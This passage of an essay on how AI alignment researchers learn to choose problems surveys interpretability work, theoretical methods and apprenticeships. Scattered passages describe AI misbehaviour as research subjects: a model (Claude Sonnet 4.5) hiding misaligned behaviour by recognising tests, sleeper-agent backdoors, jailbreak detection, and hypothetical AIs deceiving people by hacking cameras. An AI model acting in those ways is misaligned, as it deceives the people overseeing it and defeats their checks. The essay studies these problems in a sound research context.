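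A commenter who had also stopped working on impact measures agreed with Turner about those, but asked why he regretted his work on power-seeking. Turner imagined someone in the future saying that alignment might not have been solved without that work, and thought it sounded absurd, though he conceded that this kind of exercise can make any research look small. The commenter didn't find it absurd, because others might use Turner's mathematics to build systems without incentives to seek power. The commenter had also pointed many researchers at DeepMind to the paper because it explained the danger in a form they respected.

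The commenter is probably right that the paper was useful. Turner could still be right that he should have stopped, since he might have done something more useful with the time. Neither the theorems nor their reception can show whether he would have.

### A team changes direction

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind worked on sparse autoencoders for most of 2024. The researchers scored each one by how accurately it rebuilt a network's internal activity from a given number of components. They found designs that improved the score, but nobody knew how useful a better score was. Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

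The team began to make progress when they asked what they could do with the tool. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, described a test of ways to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They had expected a detector built from a few meaningful components to be less likely to rely on accidental features of its training data, and so to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the network's activity. They trained both on about 4,000 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks.

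The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single component couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Nanda's advice is designed to produce failures like this one, in which the team had made a prediction, had a reason for it and tested it against a strong alternative. Even so, Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but not enough on its own to change direction, and said it was extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They were more worried that tests of the tool on other tasks had also gone badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders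 even at spotting faulty datasets, which had been the main success of the March project. The two results aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for sparse autoencoders misled the researchers at first, and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to win. A less careful group could have stopped at the promising results, missed the failure, and concluded that the autoencoders were better.

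Later work helps explain why the team's original score was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. As with Olah's printers, a high score was possible with most of the hard part still undone.

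In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* turned the experience into a general policy. Each project should have a goal that matters for making advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task" that tracks progress towards it and can be measured on today's models. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team limits this to two weeks. After that, researchers look for a task that would show whether they have found anything, and move on if there isn't one.

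The team's favourite example is from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activity as it ran. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, didn't beat this crude method.

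The case for testing earlier is strong. The team's March write-up already contained the failed prediction and the doubts about the old score, so they didn't invent the lesson in December to justify a new policy. It is less clear how well the policy will choose problems. The team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a proxy task but miss strategic deception.

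In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their effects. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years. This is a good objection to choosing every project by its expected use, but it is weaker against proxy tasks, because the team also accepts predictions that test whether researchers have understood something. Newton could have met this standard by predicting the path of a planet. The team also says that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several.

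### Starting from what works

Perez learns from his own projects mainly by running many small ones. He often uses forward-chaining, starting from a method or result that looks promising now, rather than back-chaining, which starts from the final goal and works back to what it requires. Perez once woke up wondering whether a language model would respond in an interesting way to questions about whether it was being trained or tested. He hadn't ranked this among the most important problems in alignment, but he knew that people cared about it, and he loses only a few hours when an idea like this fails. He tried some questions on a model and used what he found to think about a larger project.

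When he sees people doing a task by hand, his instinct is to tell them to try a language model, a habit that clearly comes from this kind of experience. As an intern at DeepMind, he was searching through large datasets for hard questions to put to language models when a colleague suggested that a language model could write them. The results were so good that the project changed direction within a week. On another project, he was paying contractors to write tests of a model's behaviour, and each round took about a week. He told his collaborators on a Friday that he would get models to write the tests instead, and he had working tests by the end of the weekend.

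Perez also has rules for avoiding slow failures. He is wary of a project if each experiment takes more than a day, and more so if the first one takes a month to set up. He makes exceptions for very good ideas, and suggests training models on human feedback may have been one. He says a common trap is making some progress, but not fast enough. His remedy is to keep other promising projects in mind, because it is easier to leave a mediocre project for a better one than to admit it has failed. Turner's experience fits this. Daniel Tan, another writer on alignment, reported a similar change in February 2026, when he became much more decisive about dropping things.

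A commenter on the interview thought Perez was a poor model for choosing projects. The commenter saw Perez's method as doing what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. They expected this to reliably produce papers that get discussed, but thought someone else would probably have done similar work anyway and that it wouldn't change how people think or what they build.

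Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing research agendas are promising but have too few people working on them, so a fast, competent researcher could, for example, double the amount of good work on one of them. He agrees that his approach is wrong if the existing agendas are poor or already get too much attention. He added that he does some back-chaining himself.

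Much of the dispute is about what counts as a good outcome. For the commenter, a good project changes the direction of the field and wouldn't have happened otherwise. Perez also counts speeding up a promising agenda that someone else invented. Olah's view is in between. He says it is valuable to bring an important result forward by a week or a month, but he mostly tries to work on things that others undervalue. Settling the matter for a particular paper would require knowing how soon another group would have written it, which nobody can observe.

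The objection is more serious when applied to learning. Someone who forward-chains learns daily whether experiments worked but rarely whether they mattered. After a hundred experiments, they will probably be good at spotting what works quickly, and they could easily mistake this skill for taste in problems. Getting published would reinforce the mistake, as it may have for Turner.

Perez gets feedback on a project's importance from other people. Before committing to a project, he writes two pages on the problem, the proposed solution and the experiments, and sends them to researchers he respects. The most relevant criticism is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely, and he says he has learned a lot from hearing this from people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He also recognises that some choices need thought before any experiment. His colleague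 Evan Hubinger spent a week considering which kinds of dangerous model they should build to study, which partly led to the "sleeper agents" project. That project found that standard safety training could fail to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model. Perez says the uncertainty during that week wasn't empirical, because they were still deciding what would be interesting to show.

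## Learning taste from reading and written exercises

Researchers can learn how someone else's project turned out by reading the paper, without doing the work themselves. At two hours per paper, they could read 80 papers in the 160 working hours of a month-long project. They may wait years to find out whether a problem they choose today mattered, but they can already look up what became of a problem that someone else chose in 2017.

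John Schulman, a machine-learning researcher best known for the training method PPO, argues in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) that people develop taste in problems by watching which ideas later researchers build on and which they ignore as too complicated, too fragile or too small an improvement. To speed this up, he recommends reading many papers critically and discussing them with people who know the subject better. He also suggests skimming unexceptional papers to see which ideas have come into wide use.

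A reader could turn this into an exercise by taking the papers from a conference three years ago, guessing which ones other researchers built on, and checking. This would test their sense of what became popular, though, and popular ideas can disappoint. Nanda now considers small improvements to sparse autoencoders, including some he worked on, one of interpretability's fads. Someone who learned taste from the most-used ideas of 2024 would probably have proposed another autoencoder design. Nanda warns that newcomers who catch up through the literature may not realise the field has moved on.

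Schulman also thinks most students give up textbooks too early. A conference paper usually contains one main new idea and a background section too short to learn from, while a good textbook puts decades of ideas in order. He suggests splitting reading time about evenly between the two at first, and reading the opening and closing chapters of PhD theses for an expert's view of a field's past and future direction. He also recommends that beginners reimplement published methods. They already know how well the method should perform, so if their version does worse, the fault is usually in their own execution. This makes reimplementation good training in technique, but it doesn't give them practice in choosing what to build.

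### Guessing before reading on

Once people have read a result, they easily believe they would have expected it. To counter this, Nanda recommends predicting a paper's methods, results and limitations before reading them. The reader starts with only the motivation and writes down the experiment they would run. They then read the method, compare it with their own, and write down the result they expect and why before reading the actual results.

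Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked a question that suits this exercise, because a well-informed reader could easily get the answer wrong. (Anyone who has seen the title knows the answer, so a colleague would have to copy out the motivation for them.)

A sparse autoencoder often splits a network's activity into tens of thousands of components, too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore have a language model write an explanation of each component, then test how well the explanation predicts where the component becomes active. They often take a high score as a sign that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. The motivating question is whether that inference is correct.

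At this point the reader stops and designs an experiment. The obvious one is to give the network random weights, so that it has learned nothing, and see whether the scores fall.

Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but in one they kept the vectors that represent each word. As a control, they also fed the trained model new random noise in place of every word, even when a word was repeated.

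The reader can learn from the method before seeing any results. Someone who had planned to use only the untrained model would have missed that its weights may differ greatly in size from the trained ones, which Heap and colleagues suspect affects some of the measurements. A plan without the control would leave the reader unable to tell whether similar scores meant that the scoring was broken.

The next step is to predict the result, and many informed readers would expect a clear gap between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues had found such a gap in single-layer models in 2023, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

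In the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, so the 2023 finding held there but didn't carry over to larger models.

A reader who predicted a gap now has to find the assumption that failed, which was probably that a component is easy to explain only if the network has learned something. Many components respond to just one word or a handful. Even a random network passes on some information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a component for that word, and that component is trivial to explain. This fits the other measurements, in which components in later layers responded to a wider variety of words in the trained models but not in the random ones. Heap and colleagues leave the full mechanism open.

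Asking what an untrained network would score is useful in other projects too. As in a research log, the written reason is worth checking even when the guess was correct. For example, the control shows that anyone who predicted the overlap because they thought the scores were pure noise was right only by luck.

When a paper's reviews are public, as they are for several machine-learning conferences, readers can also guess the reviewers' comments before reading them. This tests how well they know other researchers' taste, though that taste isn't always good.

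### What the literature leaves out

Researchers mostly publish what worked. If 95% of published papers report a success, a reader who predicts success every time will be right 95% of the time without being able to tell a good idea from a bad one. By the measure used earlier for mentors' ratings, learning whether a published idea worked would then give the reader at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if half of the papers reported failures. Readers therefore do better to predict something more specific, such as how large the improvement will be or which simple method would match it.

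Publication bias also hides why people gave up on an approach. In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes being drawn, as a beginner, to methods with strong theoretical justification and mathematics he could barely grasp. He thought mastering them would show him truths few others could reach. He chose Bayesian machine learning partly because PILCO, then the only successful algorithm of its kind, worked by estimating its own uncertainty. He spent years understanding and trying nearly every idea in the field, and only then saw why the approach would never work. PILCO turned out to be more or less a one-off. He felt scammed, because the professors and experienced postdocs must have known and hadn't told him.

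Chan's failed project at CHAI used methods from the same field, and impressive papers had made those methods look straightforward too. Even a careful researcher who reads only the papers in such a field sees the successes and the theoretical arguments, while the reasons for doubt may be shared only in conversation. Garriga-Alonso now distrusts any research direction that requires a lot of mathematics and has a lot of promise instead of impressive results. This rule is useful for choosing what to read, though it would also have excluded some ideas that took decades to work.

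Many published papers are flawed. Nanda says new researchers often assume that everything in a paper was reasonable or principled, when even great papers contain makeshift choices and some papers are false. So when a result contradicts a reader's prediction, the paper may be wrong, and a reader who changes their mind after every such surprise will absorb the literature's mistakes. Nanda thinks finding the flaws is itself educational.

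Schulman adds that even if every paper were correct, someone who looks to the literature for their next project would risk duplicating other people's work, because researchers around the world read the same papers and get similar ideas from them. He recommends choosing a specific goal instead. His own was to get a simulated robot to learn to run. When DeepMind's results on Atari games drew many researchers to a method called Q-learning, he had already tried it on his own problem and decided that it didn't suit, so he stayed with a different family of methods, which led to PPO.

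### Olah's other exercises

Besides asking a mentor to rate ideas, Olah suggests four exercises in *Research Taste Exercises*. Most are ways to find out about more ideas than a researcher has time to try. He calls the piece a rough note and says he might not stand by it if he thought about it more.

The first is to pay attention when other people try your ideas. If you brainstorm seriously, you will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one you pursue, and other researchers will eventually test some of the rest. It can hurt to see somebody else publish your idea, but Olah points out that you get the feedback without doing the work. A dated list of ideas, with a prediction beside each, would make it fairer to compare what you expected with what happened. Publication bias is a problem too, because if no paper appears, you can't tell whether nobody tried the idea or several people tried and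 failed.

Olah also recommends asking researchers how they pick problems and what their big picture is. Preetum Nakkiran, a machine-learning researcher, replied to him that papers almost never explain these things. Olah has noticed that PhD students often spend a short meeting with a visiting researcher pitching their own project, and he suspects they would learn more by asking how the visitor chooses problems. Nanda asks people where they disagree most with other researchers, or why they aren't working on a particular alternative. He also stresses that some people choose a direction because they think it is the most important, while others choose it because it suits them or is fun. A trainee who misses this difference could assume that a researcher considers a direction the most important when they chose it for personal reasons.

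Olah suggests reading the history of science and asking why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. One of his favourite books is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn argued that scientists usually work on puzzles set by a shared framework, and that a new framework changes which problems seem worth solving. History lets a reader see how a choice of problem turned out fifty years later, which no mentor or experiment can do. But historians write mostly about people who ignored their contemporaries and were right, so a fair comparison would also have to include the forgotten researchers who were just as stubborn but wrong.

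The last exercise is to ask how your taste, and that of the collaborators and advisors who influenced it, has been wrong over the last few years.

A recent example comes from interpretability, where researchers generally believed that a language model's individual neurons were poor units for explaining its behaviour. That belief was a large part of why they built sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by looking for the smallest set of units that accounts for how a model matches verbs to their subjects. Earlier comparisons had measured each processing block's output, where single coordinates have no special meaning. Measuring the neurons inside the block instead made the sets about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders, so that about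 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly.

The result shows that part of the case against neurons came from a weak comparison, though it covers only one fairly simple grammatical task and doesn't establish that neurons are the right units for everything. Someone doing Olah's exercise a few years earlier might have asked which experiment had ruled neurons out and whether the comparison had been fair.

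Olah's essay also includes suggestions from other researchers. Rachel Prudden imagines that another group has already published the paper she has in mind, and asks whether she would be excited to read it. Before committing more than a month to a project, Nakkiran writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what he expects to find. Olah notes that many of these suggestions are ways of using good taste rather than building it. Nakkiran's exercise could also build taste if the researcher later compared the expected findings with the actual ones.

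### Catching up

Few of these researchers say that reading formed their own taste. Olah says that some activities like his exercises helped him, but he doesn't say which. Schulman bases his advice on his experience doing research and advising others. When he explains his best-known work, he credits his goal, his early exploration and his strength in optimisation. A textbook on optimisation is among his favourites, so reading probably contributed, but he doesn't say so. Garriga-Alonso thinks taste is tacit knowledge, a skill people can't fully put into words, and that nobody can really pass it on without direct experience.

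Nanda recommends active reading, but he says he formed his own views through conversations, internships and Olah's frameworks. He considers some time spent reading and thinking valuable, but thinks doing nothing else is a mistake. He tells newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics before starting small projects, because academic types often read for months before writing any code.

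Turner regrets some of his studying. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he says he wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, who knew a lot about many subjects. He worked through analysis, geometry and topology, partly out of curiosity and partly because he felt he owed a debt until he reached their level. He thinks he could have stopped in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself, but he didn't recognise the mistake until 2021. Without a list of prerequisites, he would have had no clear way to improve and would have felt adrift.

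Still, Turner says he is proud of having learned a lot of mathematics. He regrets his reasons for studying and what he avoided by doing it. Shlegeris, one of the people whose knowledge Turner had been trying to match, replied that he had studied science largely because he found it exciting, and that he didn't want fear of being judged to be anyone's reason for studying it.

Another commenter defended trying to catch up with well-known researchers. The commenter argued that alignment now has some established results, which those researchers tend to know, so trying to match them is a decent way for a beginner to learn the results. This is a good argument for reading the alignment literature, but a weaker one for studying topology.

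Turner also gives reading the most direct credit in any of these accounts. He told Yudkowsky in the comments that some of his sudden improvement in 2022 came from reading a fictional story Yudkowsky had been writing online. In the passage that struck him, a character who catches himself thinking the same thought two or three times stops to work out why.

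## How theorists say they learn without experiments

Theorists who study AI systems that don't exist yet can't run experiments on them or find the answers to their questions in old papers. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu get feedback from examples instead. They decide exactly what should happen in a small case, then check whether an idea produces that result.

### Propose and refute

In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for ways of training AI that avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a method as soon as he can tell one plausible story in which it fails, even if the story is unlikely. This makes the work faster, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it would behave in practice.

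Christiano gives three examples of methods, each meant to fix the one before. The simplest is to have an AI predict what its cameras would show under various plans, and choose the plan whose video people like best. This fails if the AI understands the world better than people do, since it could find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows them fake footage they like. The second method, called iterated amplification, adds AI assistants that help people evaluate the plans. It fails if the AI's knowledge of events off camera is too complicated for the assistants to break into pieces and check.

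The next repair is to search only for models of the world that a person can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts its camera footage by simulating every atom. A person's model would need the same atoms to predict equally well, and any extra facts linking those atoms to things people care about would add complexity without improving the predictions. He then noticed that this story was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But he found the same difficulty when he assumed only that the AI thinks in terms that are simpler than atoms and still alien to people.

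Failure stories therefore need testing too, and Christiano says people learn to construct them by repeatedly making vague ones precise. He compares this to theoretical computer science. A theorist might suspect that an algorithm will struggle on a network made of two dense clusters joined by two links. A theorist who has written out many such networks in full can usually predict how the details would work out without writing them out again. This is the closest he comes to explaining how the judgement forms. He admits that the computer scientist's intuition is better grounded, since nobody can specify a story about the world completely.

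### Two cameras and a diamond

Xu describes the smaller steps in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*. The researcher decides what they want in a realistic case, translates that into a case simple enough to work through by hand, proposes a general algorithm, and looks for a case where it does the wrong thing. Then they revise the algorithm or their idea of what they wanted.

His example comes from eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Christiano and Xu worked on this at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. Suppose an AI guards a diamond that people watch through two cameras. The AI may know that somebody has tampered with the cameras. People want it to answer from that knowledge, but it might instead learn to give the answer they would reach by looking at the screens.

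Xu reduces this to logic. Let d be true if the diamond is there, and let hx and hy be true if somebody has hacked camera x or camera y to show a diamond. What the cameras show is then

x := d OR hx

y := d OR hy

The task is to find a rule for reading the right answer off the AI's internal variables. Reporting d would be right. Reporting "x AND y", meaning that both cameras show a diamond, would be wrong, and working through all eight cases shows where:

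| Diamond there | x hacked | y hacked | "Both cameras show it" | "It is there and nobody hacked anything" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | **yes** | no |

The camera rule is right in seven cases out of eight and fails when there is no diamond and somebody has hacked both cameras. This counterexample fits on one line and anyone can check it, but an ordinary experiment could easily miss it. If the diamond is missing half the time and each camera has an independent 1% chance of being hacked, the failure occurs once in 20,000 examples, and a test on 1,000 random examples has only about a 5% chance of including it.

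The last column shows a rule that Xu asks about but doesn't settle. The rule never reports a missing diamond as present, but it gives "no" in three cases where the diamond is there. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the researcher wanted, so they have to go back to the realistic case to decide.

Xu then supposes that the two hacks always happen together, so both cameras show d OR h. Swapping d and h leaves the equations unchanged. No rule based only on these equations could tell a diamond from a hack, so the simplified problem is impossible to solve. Xu takes this as a reason to ask what the simple model leaves out.

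Another of his variants suggests one answer. In it, an object can block a camera's view of the diamond, but a hacker can still feed a false picture into that camera. If something blocks only camera x, a real diamond appears only on camera y, while a hack appears on both, so the diamond and the hack now play different roles. This gives the researcher something definite to try next, though it doesn't solve the problem, because an algorithm would still need a reason to prefer the variable that an object can block.

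Xu warns against rejecting an algorithm because it seems "intuitively broken", since most of the learning comes from working out exactly why it breaks. He also warns against examples that are too easy. A theorist's algorithm can pass every example only because a crude preference for simple answers is enough to pass them all, just as a complicated machine-learning method sometimes does well only because it imitates a simple one. The researchers who tested sparse autoencoders against weak baselines had the same problem with real data.

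He usually spends a day or two on each step and starts to worry after about three. At that pace, a theorist who works 230 days a year could complete all four steps 30 to 60 times, while Olah says a researcher gets few real tests of an idea. The count is rough because the steps overlap in practice.

A theorist can run this loop alone, but Xu worked most of it out in conversation with Christiano. The loop depends on knowing which failure stories are plausible, and the easiest way to learn that is probably to watch someone else accept and reject many of them.

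### A warning that took two years

Christiano's history shows that the loop leaves much to the researcher's judgement. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled an early objection to iterated amplification, an approach that breaks a hard task into pieces for helpers. The objection was that the approach seemed unable to translate between two languages if each helper knew only one. Shah asked what had changed to make Christiano take such objections seriously enough to look for a different algorithm.

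Christiano remembered discussing the example in about 2016. He had thought that the necessary learning could happen inside the amplification process, and until mid-2017 he found it plausible that the approach would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed new ingredients. He had been unclear about what an AI would have to do to be safe, and needed to work through a lot of examples before he felt confident. He says his views stopped changing so quickly in large part because he moved to more applied work in 2016.

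He had the counterexample from the start but needed about two years to decide what it proved. Even in 2021 he didn't think it was very obvious that the approach couldn't work. The camera example is much easier to learn from because the equations leave no room for dispute.

His remark about applied work describes an exception to the advice to test ideas against reality early. He says applied work left him less time for the thinking that would have exposed this mistake, though it may have taught him other things.

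### Bacteria, markets and an apprentice

John Wentworth learned from systems that already exist. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (episode 15), he says he came to alignment through biology and economics. He had been studying *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards sugar by keeping its direction while the concentration rises and tumbling to a random new one when it falls. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their equations contain nothing that corresponds to a goal or a belief. Wentworth later saw the same gap between description and mathematics in neural networks.

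Wentworth used markets to test a theorem. Certain results in decision theory imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system by trading with it, the system acts as though it were maximising a single measure of value. Nobody can easily extract money from an efficient market, so he looked for its measure of value. He found an existing result in economics showing that even an ideal market need not have one, because its prices depend on how wealth came to be distributed among the traders.

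Suppose a market holds 150 shares each of Apple and Google. One group of traders keeps 80% of its wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other group does the reverse. If the groups are equally rich, the shares trade one for one. If earlier trades have left the Apple enthusiasts with 78% of the wealth, one Apple share costs about two Google shares. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no single set of preferences over those holdings can explain both prices.

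Wentworth concluded that the theorem had an unstated assumption that preferences don't depend on the path taken to reach a situation. This is close to an experimental refutation, and it required no future AI. It also supports the commenter on Altair's essay who said that theorists already had test cases.

He thinks this kind of skill carries over between fields. If a problem needed only specialist knowledge, specialists would probably have solved it, so more general skills should help with the problems that nobody understands. Alignment is a bad place to practise these skills because the feedback is so poor. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), he set out to train somebody according to this theory.

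Wentworth's apprentice, Aysajan, taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Wentworth wanted to train a researcher because he thought it was hopeless to search for one who already had every necessary skill. If five skills are unrelated and one person in five has any given one, only about one person in 3,000 has them all, whereas learning all five should take at most about five times as long as learning one. He also thought some of the skills were tacit, and that an apprentice would pick them up only by working closely with him, ideally every day.

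The plan was for Aysajan to spend a few months on hard problems, mostly outside alignment. His early tasks included to read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and every course description from MIT or Caltech. He also looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the assumptions of a theorem that derives the rules of probability. Then he would settle on ten to twenty hard problems of his own. Wentworth didn't choose a measure of success in advance because he expected a good result to be obvious.

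In a comment on the post a little over a year later, Wentworth wrote that the cycle of practice on hard problems never really started. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom over what to work on, and they had spent much of the early period choosing problems. He now thought he should have assigned problems first and left choosing them for later.

One narrower exercise, thinking of a typical example, seems to have worked. While they were doing some mathematics, Wentworth asked Aysajan to sketch the mental picture behind what he had just written, and Aysajan didn't have one. Wentworth told AXRP that after a few of these exercises, he saw a very noticeable improvement within a week or two. He later wished they had started there, because he thinks the skill makes all technical study more productive.

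The experiment can't establish much about the theory because it had one apprentice, no comparison and no measure. The failure is still informative, since Wentworth had good reason to hope for success and instead described specific mistakes. It is also evidence against having beginners start by choosing problems, at least with this much freedom.

### Three projects in three weeks

Wentworth's trainees in the MATS programme started with problem selection. Garrett and colleagues drew a tree with "Alignment" at the top, listed the problems that make it hard, then the problems behind those, and looked for any that kept coming up. They noticed that nobody had exact definitions of concepts such as agency, and decided to find a general procedure for producing them. They planned to test it by having people define simpler concepts such as roundness.

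Wentworth called one trainee project the best he had heard yet. The trainees dropped it after reading a probability textbook and talking to Alex Turner. They later explained in a footnote that it was among the first projects in their group that Wentworth had looked at, and that the others were even worse. A trainee who mistakes a ranking for an endorsement can easily waste weeks on a weak project.

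Their next idea was an improved version of information theory. When Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment, they didn't have a good one, so they dropped that idea too. They ended up planning an experiment to study which of a language model's weights change during reinforcement learning, which seems to make models act more like agents. One commenter doubted that they could separate changes in agency from changes in ability or goals, and suggested trying smaller models first.

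The trainees thought their early ideas had too little contact with reality, and that they should have looked for several important problems instead of the single most important one. They had also avoided existing research to keep their thinking fresh. In retrospect, they would have drawn the tree once before reading that research and again afterwards. These lessons are sensible, but the trainees reached them after three weeks, before anyone could know whether the final project was better than the two they had abandoned.

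Yudkowsky's question is worth copying. It applies Xu's demand for a concrete case to the choice of problem, and researchers can use it to reject a project before spending months on the mathematics.

### Going round the same loop

Caspar Oesterheld works on decision theory and on how AI systems might bargain with each other. In *How to do conceptual research*, Nguyen (2024) asked him how he arrived at his main ideas, and he described three quite different routes.

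One idea, surrogate goals, is to give an AI an extra goal so that any threats against it target something harmless. Oesterheld had spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work on bargaining, over two years, before he thought of it. Much of that time went into narrow projects, including one on how moral advocacy in China might affect future bargaining problems. He also thought about bargaining in general on most days, on walks or in conversation. He often went over a familiar argument that an AI with values chosen to help it bargain would just be bargaining aggressively. The idea came from a conversation with a colleague, Tobias Baumann, in which Oesterheld asked whether the change in values could be made less bad for the other side.

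Oesterheld thinks he would have missed it if he had refused to go over the old argument again. Revisiting an argument usually shows that a new angle doesn't work, which he considers normal. He thinks the long immersion gave him useful heuristics. He also thinks it is probably fruitless to consider a subject only at a very high level, and joked that "you have to pass the time somehow". The narrow projects gave him something definite to do, while the general thinking kept him from working through irrelevant technical questions.

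Within about a day of a call on related topics, he had another idea, that agents who reason alike may have grounds to cooperate even if they can never interact. He hadn't researched the area deeply and finds the idea fairly obvious, so he has trouble saying what led him to it. Perhaps he just had the right concepts in mind at the same time.

Only the third route, Oesterheld's, looks much like Xu's. He began with an exact question, how to build an agent that follows a particular decision theory. He turned to the literature on prediction markets and found an economics paper with a clear formal framework. Its method relied on random choices, which ruled it out for his agent, so he tried to extend it and arrived at a mechanism called decision auctions.

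His account of surrogate goals conflicts with Xu's advice. Xu says a theorist should be able to show progress over days and weeks through concrete examples or algorithms, and shouldn't settle for a sense of understanding more. A commenter on Xu's essay objected that Darwin spent about a year between seeing how breeders change animals and realising that selection could also happen in nature. Darwin read, wrote and talked to breeders in that time, but the commenter wouldn't call that obvious, concrete progress.

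Xu's rule would probably have stopped some of Oesterheld's loops too early, but a researcher without such a rule can keep looping for years without progress and mistake that for immersion. Nguyen interviewed Oesterheld because his ideas had succeeded, so we can't tell from the interview how often such loops produce nothing. Oesterheld's mixture of narrow projects and general thinking seems a reasonable compromise, since the narrow projects would have produced something even if the general thinking hadn't.

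Oesterheld also credits some flawed reasoning. As a teenager, he decided that automating the proof of theorems was a better use of time than proving them himself, and this led him to read about AI. He thinks acting on such "big deal" intuitions was definitely better than discarding them, even though they were only partly reliable. He now works at Redwood Research, where, according to his MATS profile, he tries to improve AI models' reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can verify.

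### A year at MIRI

The least successful of these apprenticeships was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent foundations began. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses Kwa's year on a small team under Nate Soares. (Bird Concept and Raemon are user names.) The team was doing "deconfusion", which MIRI defined in 2018 as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (quoted on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page).

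Soares taught Kwa's team to look for two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, and to work through concrete cases and theorems until the conflict was resolved. Kwa had heard from Lawrence Chan that researchers at CHAI once did something similar. Theorems implied that nobody could infer a person's preferences from behaviour alone, yet people do this fairly well when they watch each other. CHAI moved on to ordinary theory and experiments quite soon, but Kwa's team never reached that stage.

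Kwa's team would take up a problem, find after days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and abandon it. Kwa says they learned very little from this. Xu, by contrast, says that he and his colleagues gained significant intuition from proposals that failed. The difference is probably that an algorithm that fails on a specific case gives researchers a counterexample and a reason for the failure. A team that abandons a direction because it seems intractable has neither, and can't tell whether a better researcher would have succeeded.

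The supervision made this worse. Soares met the team for about four hours a day, one week in six, and withheld most of his own detailed thinking because he feared it would help people build more powerful AI. Kwa found that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought somebody had misunderstood, so the team disagreed with him less. Nobody on the team had much research experience. Kwa did learn to think more concretely about how minds work, which was the main skill Soares wanted to teach. But Kwa adds that the whole field had more concrete research directions by the end of the year, which may partly explain his clearer view of the problem.

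He would also have left earlier if he had heard sooner about the problems Buck Shlegeris pointed out in a conversation near the end. He then looked for projects with better feedback, and was most excited about interpretability and about control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy.

### Was the problem worth choosing?

The table of cameras and diamonds proves that one rule is wrong, but it can't show that reading answers off an AI's internal variables matters. A theorist could become very good at finding counterexamples, much as an experimenter can get good at producing quick results, and still spend a career on a problem that never mattered.

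Abram Demski, who did agent-foundations research at MIRI, gives a partial answer in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). He describes a cooperative game in which a Builder proposes a plan and states its assumptions, and a Breaker looks for cases where it fails. He recommends applying it to the whole alignment problem for a while before choosing a smaller problem. If the plans keep depending on an undefined term, such as "agent" or "optimisation", the researcher has a reason to work on that term. They also know which plan the answer has to fit into, which matters because a piece solved in isolation may not fit into any plan.

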